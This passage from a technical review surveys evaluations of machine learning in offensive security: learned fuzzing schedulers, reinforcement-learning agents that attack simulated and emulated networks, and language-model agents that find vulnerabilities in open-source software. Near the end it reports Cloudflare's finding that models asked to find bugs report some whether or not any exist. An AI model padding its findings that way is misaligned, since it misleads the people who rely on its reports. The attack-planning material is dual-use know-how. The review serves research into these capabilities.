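A fair test therefore gives every fuzzer the same starting files, processor cores and hours, and counts the time spent on training. It measures coverage by running all the saved files through the same version of the program. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least 24 hours per run and ideally ten or more runs. Nicolae and colleagues recommend 30, because the learned fuzzers' results can vary more. Three runs each are too few for the usual rank-based test, because even if two fuzzers are equally good, there is a one in ten chance that every run of one will beat every run of the other. Of the 150 papers, 63% used no statistical test.

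The number of bugs found is a better measure than coverage because finding bugs is the goal, but counting crashes can greatly overstate that number. Counts of CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, can also mislead. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers and found that developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43%. Another 26% were not yet public, and most of the rest were invalid or ignored.

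The most informative test of whether learning helps is to replace the learned part with random choice and keep everything else the same. If the results don't get worse, learning didn't cause the improvement.

### Learning where to spend time

Machine learning can play a more modest part in fuzzing by choosing which saved file to mutate next or which kind of mutation to use. This resembles a multi-armed bandit, a simple reinforcement-learning problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Learning to make these choices is much easier than learning to predict the behaviour of a whole program, because new coverage is common early on, which gives the fuzzer informative feedback after every run.

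T-Scheduler, designed by Luo and colleagues, keeps two counts for each edge, α and β. When a file follows the edge, α goes up by one if this leads to a discovery, and β goes up by one if it doesn't. Both start at 1, so after three discoveries and one failure the estimated chance of another discovery is α/(α + β) = 4/6. To choose an edge, T-Scheduler draws a random number from a distribution around each estimate, a method called Thompson sampling. The distribution is wider when there is little data, so edges with short records are sometimes chosen over edges with higher estimates. T-Scheduler also favours edges that few files reach.

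Luo and colleagues compared T-Scheduler with 11 other schedulers on 35 programs and reported consistent improvements on 26. They also found that a more elaborate RL scheduler, AFL-HIER, had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s hand-written rules and gave no better results. Overhead matters because time spent choosing files leaves less time for running them. If a scheduler halves the number of runs per second, each run has to be twice as productive on average to achieve the same results.

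Independent tests of such methods have had mixed results. EcoFuzz uses a bandit algorithm to choose files, and its inventors reported that it found more "paths" per run than its rivals. Schloegel and colleagues measured ordinary code coverage on three of the programs where EcoFuzz had found the most paths, and it covered less code than AFL on all three. They also tested DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary method to adjust the mix of mutations during a run. They found no statistically significant difference when they replaced its learned mix with a random one that changed at regular intervals.

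Havoc_MAB, which chooses mutations with a bandit algorithm, a very simple kind of learner, did much better. In tests by Nicolae and colleagues, it had the highest coverage on eight of 23 programs. Only AFL++ led on more, even though Havoc_MAB is built on the older AFL. Havoc_MAB also found many more crashes than AFL. This is probably the best independent evidence here that learning can improve a fuzzer.

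More recently, *CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested schedulers that divide time among several fuzzers working on the same program. It compared three earlier learned schedulers with its own, also called CAROL, using the same six fuzzers on nine programs containing known bugs. Each scheduler had ten 24-hour runs per program. The earlier schedulers found an average of 28.4, 28.8 and 29.0 bugs across the nine programs, and CAROL found 34.2. Running only the best single fuzzer for each program would have found 32.0, though a tester couldn't know in advance which fuzzer that was.

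CAROL bases its predictions on 15 signals, such as how long a fuzzer has gone without progress and what code it is reaching. Without those signals, its total fell to 28.0, so the learning clearly contributed. The gain is less certain on individual programs, since CAROL had a statistically clear lead over the strongest earlier scheduler on only two of the nine. Liu and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the rival schedulers, much as the NEUZZ critics had adapted NEUZZ, and a mistake in one of them could make CAROL look better than it is.

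CAROL seems to learn mostly about the specific program it is trained on. On eight of the nine programs, a model trained on the other eight predicted progress worse than a model trained on the program itself. Learning therefore transferred poorly between programs, at least when the models used only these signals.

### Why new bugs get more expensive

All these methods face diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues found that on eight of their nine programs, a typical fuzzer progressed less than 5% as fast in the second half of a run as in the first. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) used more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 programs to study how far extra computers can make up for this slowdown.

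With twice as many machines, a tester can find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines, bugs that took one machine five hours and 40 minutes would take less than a minute. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. A tester would therefore need exponentially growing computing power to keep finding new vulnerabilities at a steady rate.

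These figures are optimistic because Böhme and Falk modelled the extra machines by speeding up the clock in their records. That assumes the machines share every discovery instantly and spend no effort on coordination.

The explanation is that some bugs are far rarer than others. Suppose each random input has probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of triggering bug *i*. After *n* inputs, the expected number of different bugs found is

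S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)^*n*].

A hypothetical program has one bug that appears once in 1,000 inputs, a second that appears once in 10,000, a third that appears once in 100,000, and so on. After 10,000 inputs, a fuzzer has almost certainly found the first bug, and it has a 63% chance of having found the second and a 10% chance of having found the third. The expected total is about 1.7 bugs, rising to about 2.7 after 100,000 inputs and about 3.7 after a million. Each extra bug takes ten times as much work as the last because it is ten times rarer.

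Similarly, someone collecting baseball cards gets plenty of new cards in the first few packs but mostly duplicates in later ones. The exponential law depends on some bugs being rarer than others, so it would fail if only one bug were left or if all bugs were equally easy to find. The formula describes a black-box fuzzer, whose chances of finding a bug stay fixed, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer improves its chances as it saves files. But Böhme and Falk measured much the same pattern in two coverage-guided fuzzers.

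Using machine learning to make a fuzzer somewhat more efficient therefore finds few extra bugs. In the example, doubling the speed from 10,000 inputs to 20,000 adds only about a third of a bug. A method helps much more if it raises the odds that each input triggers a bug. If using knowledge of a file format raises those odds from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the fuzzer needs about a million times fewer inputs to find that bug. Several practitioners made this point to Böhme and Falk, arguing for better mutations and feedback instead of more machines.

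### Language models as helpers

Language models can supply some of this knowledge because they were trained on a great deal of code and many examples of common file formats. Without replacing the fuzzer, a model can write its starting files, known as seeds, or a program that generates them. It can also write a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid inputs, or a test harness, the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test.

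*ELFuzz* (2025) used a language model to write input generators, then gave the generated files to AFL++ as seeds. It compared them with seeds from other generators, including grammar-based tools. On five programs, including the database SQLite and the Python interpreter CPython, AFL++ with the model's seeds stayed ahead in coverage until the end of the experiment. The largest lead over the next-best seeds was 436%.

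This is a far bigger effect than any of the schedulers achieved. It makes sense for programs like these, because a random change to a database query usually makes it invalid, so the program rejects it before any interesting code runs. A model trained on many queries can write valid ones from the start. But the lead should shrink in longer runs, as *ELFuzz* acknowledges, because ordinary mutation gradually catches up. The seeds used for comparison also came from other generators, so the result doesn't show how AFL++ would have done with a good collection of real files.

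A fuzzer can also learn about a format without a language model. Many files store the length of a section in a field near its beginning. If a fuzzer inserts a byte into the section without updating the field, the program may reject the file. *FrameShift* (2025) describes a method that learns how to resize inputs without breaking them in this way. Versions of AFL++ and another modern fuzzer, LibAFL, that used the method had the highest coverage on 10 of 16 benchmarks, both with and without seeds. Two earlier tools for structured inputs, WEIZZ and NESTFUZZ, did worse than the unmodified modern fuzzers, so adding knowledge of structure doesn't guarantee a gain.

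Harnesses may matter even more, because they determine which code the fuzzer can reach. If no harness calls a library function, no input can trigger a bug in it, so *p*<sub>i</sub> in the formula is zero and adding machines won't help. Writing harnesses by hand takes time and some understanding of the library, so a language model that writes good ones could let fuzzers reach code that nobody has fuzzed. But a bad harness can crash by misusing a library that has no flaw. A crash is then no longer a reliable verifier, and someone has to read the code to find out whether the harness or the library is at fault, which is closer to the work of agents that look for bugs by reading code.

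## How well do reinforcement-learning agents attack networks?

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning (RL) to networks do most of their training in simulators, so their results depend a great deal on what the simulator contains. They use simulators because training on a real office network is slow and risky. Scanning a machine can take several seconds, a failed attack may disrupt a service, and restoring the network for the next attempt takes even longer. A fuzzer with its own copy of a program, by contrast, can run it thousands of times a second and restart it after every crash.

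### A small network as a POMDP

Suppose an attacker wants the files on a company's file server. From outside they can reach only the web server, which can in turn reach the file server. Each server runs Linux or Windows, and the attacker doesn't know which. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this problem with eight ingredients:

- *S*, the states. A state is everything that matters about the network at one moment. Here it is each server's operating system and the attacker's access to it (none, user or administrator). That gives 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities per server and 36 states in all.
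- *A*, the actions, such as scanning a server or running a particular exploit against it.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s*′. A Linux exploit might work 90% of the time on a Linux server and never on a Windows one.
- *R*, the reward, for example 50 points for administrator access to the file server, minus 1 for each scan and 3 for each exploit.
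- Ω, the observations, which are the possible replies, such as "Linux", "access gained" or "connection error".
- *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′. If a scan identifies the operating system correctly nine times in ten, this is 0.9 for the reply "Linux" from a Linux server.
- *b*<sub>0</sub>, the initial belief, which gives each state a probability before the first action.
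- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The attacker never sees the state, so they have to act on their belief. After each action and observation, they update it with Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

and then scale the results so that they add up to 1. If the attacker starts out 50% sure that the web server runs Linux, one scan that replies "Linux" raises this to 90%, and a second independent one raises it to about 99%.

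The belief also determines whether the attacker should scan first. Suppose scans are always right, an exploit works if it matches the operating system, and the attacker loses 1 point per scan and 3 per exploit. Scanning first loses 4 points in total. Guessing loses 3 if the guess is right and 6 if it is wrong, so an attacker who is 50% sure would lose 4.5 on average by guessing and should scan. An attacker who is 90% sure would lose only 3.3 on average and should guess. The two options are equally good when the attacker is two-thirds sure.

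Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann proposed POMDPs for penetration testing in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012) and *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013). Earlier planning programs used attack graphs, which map the possible attack steps, and assumed full knowledge of the network. Schwartz and Kurniawati's *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the POMDP approach removed this assumption, but that it was uncertain whether it performed any better. The approach was also hard to scale. Forty servers like the two above would have 6^40 states, or about 10^31, and a belief assigns a probability to each one. Sarraute and colleagues had to split the network into a separate POMDP for each target machine.

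RL avoids this calculation and doesn't require *T* or *O*. It trains a neural network to choose the next action based on past observations, using trial and error to find which actions bring reward. This takes a very large number of trials.

### Learning to keep notes

Partial observability is quite severe in the simulator StochNASim because each observation contains only the result of the latest action. If an agent identifies a host's operating system and then scans something else, the new observation no longer includes the operating system. Simon and colleagues tested five ways of handling this on networks of five to eight hosts. All five used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular RL algorithm that gradually makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They tuned each one for 250 rounds.

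| What the neural network has to work with | Training steps until results levelled off | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Latest result only | 4 million | Spread its choices fairly evenly over all types of action |
| A stack of recent results | 4 million | Scan a little, but run exploits one after another |
| Latest result and a running record | 1 million | Scan, then choose the matching attack |
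| LSTM, a network with a learned memory | 4 million | Scan, but take almost twice as many steps |
| Transformer, which can look back over past results | 2 million | Skip scanning and try every attack in turn |

The running record is a simple table of hosts and their properties. The program writes a 1 when it discovers something and never erases it. This works well because only the attacker changes anything in the simulator, so the record approaches the true state over time. Simon and colleagues point out that such a record could become brittle on a network where machines shut down or firewall rules change.

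The stack, the record and the transformer all led to solutions in about 15 to 20 steps, so you couldn't tell from the step count alone that one of them was using brute force. Brute force is reasonable when there are only a few attacks to try, but it would be much worse with a long list of attacks, or if every failure risked an alarm.

Simon and colleagues also showed that a program can easily memorise its training networks. A program trained on four fixed networks averaged a reward of 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. Another, trained on freshly generated networks, averaged 167 on both old and new networks. Even the freshly generated networks contained a pattern that programs could exploit. Most of the methods did best on networks of seven hosts, probably because the generator always put the seventh host in a predictable place.

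### A billion steps on 40 hosts

Larger networks give the program more to choose from. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, give the number of actions as

*N*<sub>h</sub> × (scans + OS × (services + processes)),

where *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of hosts and OS the number of operating systems. There is one exploit for each combination of operating system and vulnerable service, which gets the attacker into a host. There is also one attack for each combination of operating system and vulnerable process, which turns user access into administrator access. With four types of scan, two operating systems, three services and three processes, 40 hosts give

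40 × (4 + 2 × 6) = 640 actions

at every step. For StochNASim's largest networks, with eight hosts, two services and two processes, the same formula gives 96.

There are about 10^28 possible sequences of ten actions when each is chosen from 640. The number of choices can't be the whole difficulty, because learning programs mastered Go, which has 361 possible opening moves and much longer games. Unlike in Go, where the board is fully visible and the same every time, the program here faces a different hidden network in each attempt.

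NASimJax runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor and reaches 4 million steps a second, up to 80 times as many as the older simulator NASim. Five training runs of a billion steps each took less than eight hours in total on one consumer graphics card. A single run would take 32 years on a real network at one action a second.

Simon and colleagues used this speed to train two baselines, PPO and PQN. PQN estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The two did about equally well on networks of 16 and 26 hosts. On networks of 40 hosts, after a billion steps, PQN solved about 37% of the test networks and PPO about 15%. The researchers don't consider either a meaningful policy (a rule for choosing actions).

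The solve rate is a strict measure because the program must gain the required access on every sensitive host, while many real attackers would be satisfied with one. If a network has six such hosts and the program has an independent 73% chance of taking each, it will solve the whole network only about 15% of the time.

### Which networks to practise on

The baselines practised on a new random network in every attempt, a method called domain randomisation. *NASimJax* compared this with methods that select which networks to practise on. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores networks and reuses those with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the program's score and the best possible score. A stricter version of PLR learns only from the stored networks. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored networks, such as adding a service or cutting a link. This is an evolutionary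 search for useful practice networks, and RL is still used to find the attacks.

Simon and colleagues varied the density of the networks, which is the chance that two subnets (groups of hosts) are connected. In a sparse network, the attacker can't reach some subnets, so it has fewer hosts to deal with. They trained each program at one of three densities and tested it at five, with 50 test networks for each.

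In networks of 16 hosts, neither the method nor the density made much difference. In networks of 26 and 40 hosts, every method did best when it trained on the sparsest networks, even when the test networks were denser. Simon and colleagues attribute this to an accidental curriculum, in which the program learns the many short tasks in sparse networks before it encounters long ones.

Short tasks matter early in training because an untrained program can finish an attack only by luck. If it has a one-in-ten chance of passing each stage, it completes a three-stage attack about once in 1,000 attempts, but an eight-stage attack only about once in 100 million. Short tasks therefore help in a similar way to the files a coverage-guided fuzzer saves, which let it build on partial progress.

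When Simon and colleagues trained on dense networks instead, domain randomisation did much worse. With 26 hosts, it solved only about 29% of the test networks, and about 19% when the program also had an LSTM memory. With the LSTM, PLR, its stricter version and ACCEL all stayed above 90%.

ACCEL led in most of the 40-host settings when the program had no LSTM. But after training on the densest 40-host networks with an LSTM, it solved about 31%, while PLR solved about 72% and its stricter version about 55%. ACCEL makes slightly harder problems by changing ones the program can already solve, so it has few useful starting points if the generator supplies almost nothing the program can solve.

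The 72% result makes it less likely that a limit of RL explains the baselines' 15% and 37%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 72% is an average over all five densities and some of those networks were easier. But the training budget was the same billion steps, so better practice and a memory seem to have made a large difference. In StochNASim, a plain record beat an LSTM, but in the later study, adding an LSTM to the record raised solve rates in almost every setting.

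These gains required a lot of tuning. Simon and colleagues spent 1,289 hours of computer time on 2,338 runs to choose the algorithms' settings, almost three times as long as the main experiments took. They varied only the density of the connections, so the results don't show how well the programs would perform if, for example, vulnerabilities were much rarer.

### From the simulator to real machines

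An emulator replaces the simulated hosts with virtual machines that run real operating systems and services. It translates each of the agent's choices into a command for an ordinary attack tool, then translates the tool's output back for the agent. Emulation is a much better test than more simulation, but published tests have used small networks.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) presents a simulator and an emulator that a program can use interchangeably. In the simulator, the paper compares two neural networks on the computer-network layouts used in training and on new ones. The conventional design had 77,294 parameters and learned separately about the host in each position on its list. The other had 4,684 and applied the same calculation to every host, so anything it learned about one host applied to all of them. The two did about equally well on the training layouts, but the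 smaller neural network did better on new ones.

Janisch and colleagues then moved the smaller network to an emulated network of ten virtual machines: a router, the attacker's own machine and eight possible targets. In 17 steps, the program broke into the outermost host, used it to reach hosts behind a firewall, and recovered the sensitive data from one of them. Some of what it had learned in simulation was specific. It apparently recognised a type of subnet that held nothing valuable and moved on, then attacked a host running a database, which in the training networks was a sign that the host might be sensitive.

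Unlike in the simulation, connections sometimes failed, and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The program recovered by repeating the action, because a failed action left its observation unchanged and the same input usually led to the same choice. It might therefore get stuck on a host where an exploit could never work. The test was also a single run on a type of network that the program had trained on, so it shows that the move from simulation is possible but not how often it succeeds.

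Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PenGym*, measured the move more carefully, but on only three hosts. They trained five programs in NASim and five on virtual machines, then tested each group in both places. Every program reached the goal in all 20 trials. The average number of steps was:

| Program | Tested in the simulator | Tested on virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the simulator | 12.42 | 11.95 |
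| Trained on virtual machines | 7.99 | 7.72 |
| Brute force, no training | 47.00 | 47.00 |
| Random choice, no training | 102.30 | 94.80 |

The shortest possible attack took six steps. The programs trained in the simulator did as well on real machines as they had in the simulator. This isn't very surprising, because the network was the same one they had trained on, so a memorised route would have been enough. Training on real machines seems to have produced better programs, but Nguyen and colleagues say that one poorly trained program lowered the simulator group's average.

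Nguyen and colleagues also measured how long each action took. Gaining administrator rights took about 13 seconds on a virtual machine and 21 millionths of a second in NASim, so the simulator was more than 600,000 times faster for that action. But training took only 113 seconds on virtual machines, compared with 45 in the simulator, because PenGym stores the result of each successful action and reuses it. Most of its training on virtual machines is therefore a replay of stored results. In an experiment with eight hosts, training took 80 minutes on virtual machines and 35 in the simulator, but they didn't run the same repeated tests on that network.

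Random choice is a weak baseline, since people already automate penetration tests with hand-written rules. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, compared RL with Penbox, a tool that follows a decision tree. An RL algorithm called A3C solved all three test scenarios, which had two to four target machines, and variations it hadn't seen. It also needed fewer actions on average than the decision tree. But Becker and colleagues trained more than 4,000 programs to find good settings, and another standard algorithm, DQN, failed at every stage. For networks this small, writing the rules by hand might well be easier.

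### Making one host stand for many

Two hosts with the same flaw can produce quite different scan results. One may run the vulnerable program on an unusual port or have a different version of the operating system. An agent trained on only one of them may rely on details unrelated to the flaw.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to prevent this with a framework called GAP, which works in four steps:

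1. Train a program with RL on one vulnerable virtual machine, and record what the scans report.
2. Use the record as a simulation of that machine.
3. Ask a language model to write plausible variations of it, with different ports, versions and services.
4. Train on the variations with meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which the program can learn each new task quickly.

The third step is a form of domain randomisation. Human experts checked whether the language model's variations were realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested GAP on 20 known vulnerabilities. For each, they trained the program on one host and tested it on three altered hosts with the same flaw. Each test involved a single target machine, so the program never had to move through a network.

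All the methods did well on the original hosts. On the altered hosts, ordinary PPO succeeded 44% of the time, and April, an earlier method from the same group, succeeded 14% of the time. GAP succeeded 83% of the time with three generated variations, 92% with five and 91% with eight, so about five seem to be enough.

The skills carried over less completely to a different vulnerability. GAP still had to train on the new target, but the average training time fell by 40%, from 4,045 seconds to 2,429. Zhou and colleagues also found that learning slowed as they raised the number of available actions from 100 to 1,000. That is a concern for practical use, because an attacker's list of known exploits keeps growing.

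GAP is probably the most encouraging of the three tests on real machines, because it tested its programs on hosts they hadn't trained on. But the result isn't due to RL alone, since the training also used what a language model had already learned about roughly how real servers differ from one another.

### Moving between simulators

If a program has learned something general about networks, it should also work in a simulator it wasn't trained in. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tested this with programs trained in a simulator called CyberWheel. Because simulators describe networks differently, they hand-wrote a layer to translate observations and actions between them.

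With this translation layer, a program that won 99.1% of its attempts in CyberWheel won 47.4% in another simulator, NetSecGame. Without the layer, a program won 13.5% in NetSecGame, and random choice won 0.2%.

Saika and colleagues then added a neural network that learned to represent both simulators' states in similar terms. They report that this reduced the gap in success rates between the two simulators by 70%, but the gap shrank because the program's success rate in CyberWheel fell to 60.5%. Its success rate in NetSecGame also fell slightly, to 45.2%.

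The same addition made a much clearer difference in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100% over 20 attempts. But the task was short, and after the program picked a target, the hand-written layer chose the specific attack. Saika and colleagues report that their transferred programs behaved much like native ones on virtual machines. This doesn't show that the programs succeeded there, and the full virtual-machine results were left to future work.

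### What the simulators leave out and give away

The most obvious omission from NASimJax and NASimEmu is a defender. Nobody in either simulator notices an attack, blocks an address or repairs a machine, so the only penalty for a failed exploit is a small deduction from the reward. Some simulators do include defenders. In Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame*, for example, defenders can learn to detect and block attackers.

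NASimJax also leaves out the details of individual vulnerabilities, the timing of exploits, and how attackers stay in a network and get data out of it. In NASimEmu, an exploit always works in simulation if the host runs the right service, although a real service may be patched or unusually configured. Its attackers can't collect passwords on one machine and use them on another. Becker and colleagues added stolen passwords to NASim, which shows that such gaps can be filled one at a time.

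These omissions mostly make the simulated task easier than a real attack, but they can also make it harder. For example, a real attacker with a stolen password may not need an exploit.

The simulators also give the program information and guarantees that a real attacker wouldn't have. Beyond the host addresses that NASim reveals, there are at least three:

- **Every network has a solution.** NASimJax puts a vulnerable service in every subnet, and both a vulnerable service and a vulnerable process on every sensitive host. A program that keeps trying will therefore get there eventually. A real tester may face a network with no way in and has to decide when to stop. NASimEmu offers no such guarantee and lets the program choose when to finish, but Janisch and colleagues' programs couldn't make that choice sensibly, so the experiments stopped them after 20 steps.
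- **The simulator removes useless actions.** NASimJax blocks actions against hosts that the program hasn't discovered or can't reach, and attacks that don't fit a host's software. For a host with a single operating system, this removes at least six of the 12 attacks. Depending on when the simulator applies the filter, the remaining choices may also reveal what a scan was supposed to find out.
- **Scans report only exploitable software.** The services in a NASimJax host's description are all vulnerable ones, so finding a service is the same as finding a weakness. On a real host, most services have no known flaw, and working out which ones do is a large part of the job.

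Removing useless actions saves training time, and guaranteeing that each network can be solved makes solve rates comparable between networks. But with these choices, "solved 72% of networks" measures how often an agent finds a route through known weaknesses, and is only weak evidence of its chance of breaking into a company.

### What this means for the sceptical argument

The sceptic claims that machine learning depends on gradients or on a great many informative trials that are easy to run. The reinforcement-learning results fit this claim well. Even with only eight hosts and a helpful record, the program needed about a million steps, and with 40 hosts a billion steps often weren't enough.

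The evidence is mixed on the sceptic's other claim, that attack problems don't offer such trials. Network attacks provide much better feedback than the four-byte check does. A scan returns facts, an exploit either gives access or doesn't, and access to one host is a partial success that the attacker can build on. A simulator also makes it easy to run many trials. It is uncertain whether the simulator resembles the target closely enough. The tests on real machines suggest that it can, but they involved at most eight targets, with flaws for which the researchers already had working exploits. An attacker who knows little about a company's network can't build an accurate simulator of it, so they would have to rely on programs that cope with unfamiliar networks, and the evidence is weakest for those programs.

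The low solve rates on 40 hosts came from small neural networks that started with random weights and had no knowledge of computers built in. A database service was represented to them only as a 1 in a particular column. Janisch and colleagues' program had to learn through simulated attacks that this column mattered, whereas a person would guess from the word "database" that the machine might hold customer records. The failures therefore show how hard it is to learn network attack from scratch. They can't be used to predict the performance of language models, which are trained on text about databases before their first attempt (and which developers also train with RL).

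Other findings come from the task and the test, so they apply to learners of any size, including those that start with a great deal of knowledge. An agent on a partly hidden network needs some way to remember what it has found. If it practises on only a few fixed networks, it may memorise them. Two agents may also get the same score even though one scans carefully and the other tries everything.

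## What do language-model agents find in software that fuzzers miss?

A fuzzer can sample inputs without any information about what the program is for. A language-model agent works more like a human reviewer. It reads some of the source code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, runs the program to test it, and revises the hypothesis if the test fails. An agent makes far fewer attempts than a fuzzer, so it has to choose them well.

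An agent with the source code can look up the right value for the four-byte check and pass it on the first try. If the program stores only a cryptographic hash of a secret value, however, the agent still has to guess the secret.

An agent that reads the source code isn't attacking a black-box target, so its successes don't refute the claim that black-box targets are hard to search. But a lot of important software is open source, so attackers can read its source code too.

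### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams' systems each used language models and fuzzers to find and patch bugs in the same C and Java projects. They ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and wrote most of them by hand for the contest so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

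Together, the systems found 54 of the planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

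DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to the slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any successful submission, which could be a demonstrated bug, a patch, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle of these. The $152 is therefore not the average cost of finding a bug. The teams spent a total of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted bugs gives about $6,600 per bug, which overstates what one team would pay because several teams often paid to find the same bug.

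Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the planted bugs ordinary fuzzing could find alone. They ran a parallel fuzzer three times on 16 processor cores, for up to six hours each, and used only the test harnesses that could trigger a planted bug.

| Language | Planted bugs | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

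They credit language models with most of the 22 extra bugs, though it is hard to be sure because each system combined many techniques and kept incomplete logs. The clearest evidence comes from a team called All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to ordinary parallel fuzzing and found several bugs that fuzzing alone had missed. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that the team's system found 28 vulnerabilities in total, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14.

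Many of the 22 bugs were triggered only by inputs that random changes rarely produce. Some needed a valid PDF or spreadsheet with particular contents, and others needed text that matched a pattern or data that decompressed correctly. A language model can work out such requirements from the code and write a short program that builds a suitable input. The models did badly where the input required exact calculation. Every team missed two C bugs that involved encryption or similar arithmetic, because the models kept getting the calculations wrong. The fuzzer also missed both bugs.

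The systems also had a hint for 15 of the 22 bugs, because those challenges supplied a recent change to the code. The changes containing planted bugs were at most about 1,400 lines long, while a whole project could run to millions. An attacker gets the same hint whenever an open-source project publishes an update.

The gap between C and Java probably exaggerates what language models add. The Java projects came with poorer starting files, and several of their planted bugs made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The contest also doesn't show how many of the 34 fuzzable bugs a language model could have found without a fuzzer. Reliability strongly affected the rankings too. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied off-the-shelf techniques would have finished in the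 top three.

### Old bugs in heavily tested software

Nobody had searched for the planted bugs before the contest. Software that people have fuzzed for years is a harder test, because the bugs that fuzzers find easily are mostly gone. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016, according to *CyberGym* (2025).

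Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched such software in the weeks before April 2026. The prompt was little more than a request to find a vulnerability, and the procedure had three steps:

1. The model rates each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug.
2. Separate agents take one file each, starting with the most promising. Each agent reads the code, tests its suspicions on a running copy, and reports either a bug with a demonstration or no bug.
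3. Another agent reads the reports and filters out trivial bugs.

Language-model agents have found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines running an operating system known for its security. They also found a 16-year-old memory error in a video library that is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. According to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. Only a file very unlike ordinary video triggers the error. Ordinary files probably run most of the same code, in which case coverage would give a fuzzer little sign that it was getting closer. The error isn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

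The agents still did a lot of searching. They needed about 1,000 runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, to find the operating-system flaw and several dozen other bugs. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video library cost about $10,000.

Anthropic didn't give a fuzzer the same budget, so the results don't show which method finds more bugs per dollar. But if each additional bug takes exponentially more fuzzing, as Böhme and Falk found, spending another $10,000 on it would probably have revealed few new bugs in the video library, which had already been fuzzed for years.

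The same tests show how quickly models have improved. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash from 1 (basic) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced a few hundred crashes at grades 1 and 2 and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5, all ten in fully patched software.

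Agents can also find bugs that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in a cryptography library that would have let an attacker forge certificates and set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss this flaw because the program keeps running normally. Testers can give a fuzzer extra rules to check, but they have to think of the right rule first. An agent trained on text about certificates may be able to identify what the library should reject without being given a rule.

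### How much work is left for people?

Agents that report suspicions as well as crashes need someone to check them. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202:

| Reviewers' verdict | Reports | Share |
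|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

A false-positive rate of 9.4% is quite low for a tool that reads code, but it would still mean about 580 false alarms among the 6,202 reports. The severity ratings also look less accurate than they did in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger sample, reviewers lowered almost a third of the real vulnerabilities to below "high".

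The rate of false positives depends on whether the agent has a good verifier. AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, confirms memory bugs with near certainty. When Anthropic used it to check Opus 4.6's findings in Firefox, all 112 reported bugs were real. Without such a check, an agent can produce a long list of guesses. Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own code and writes that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not any exist, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumber the solid ones. It considers Mythos Preview a clear improvement, and Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team found 2,000 bugs with fewer false positives than the team would expect from human testers.

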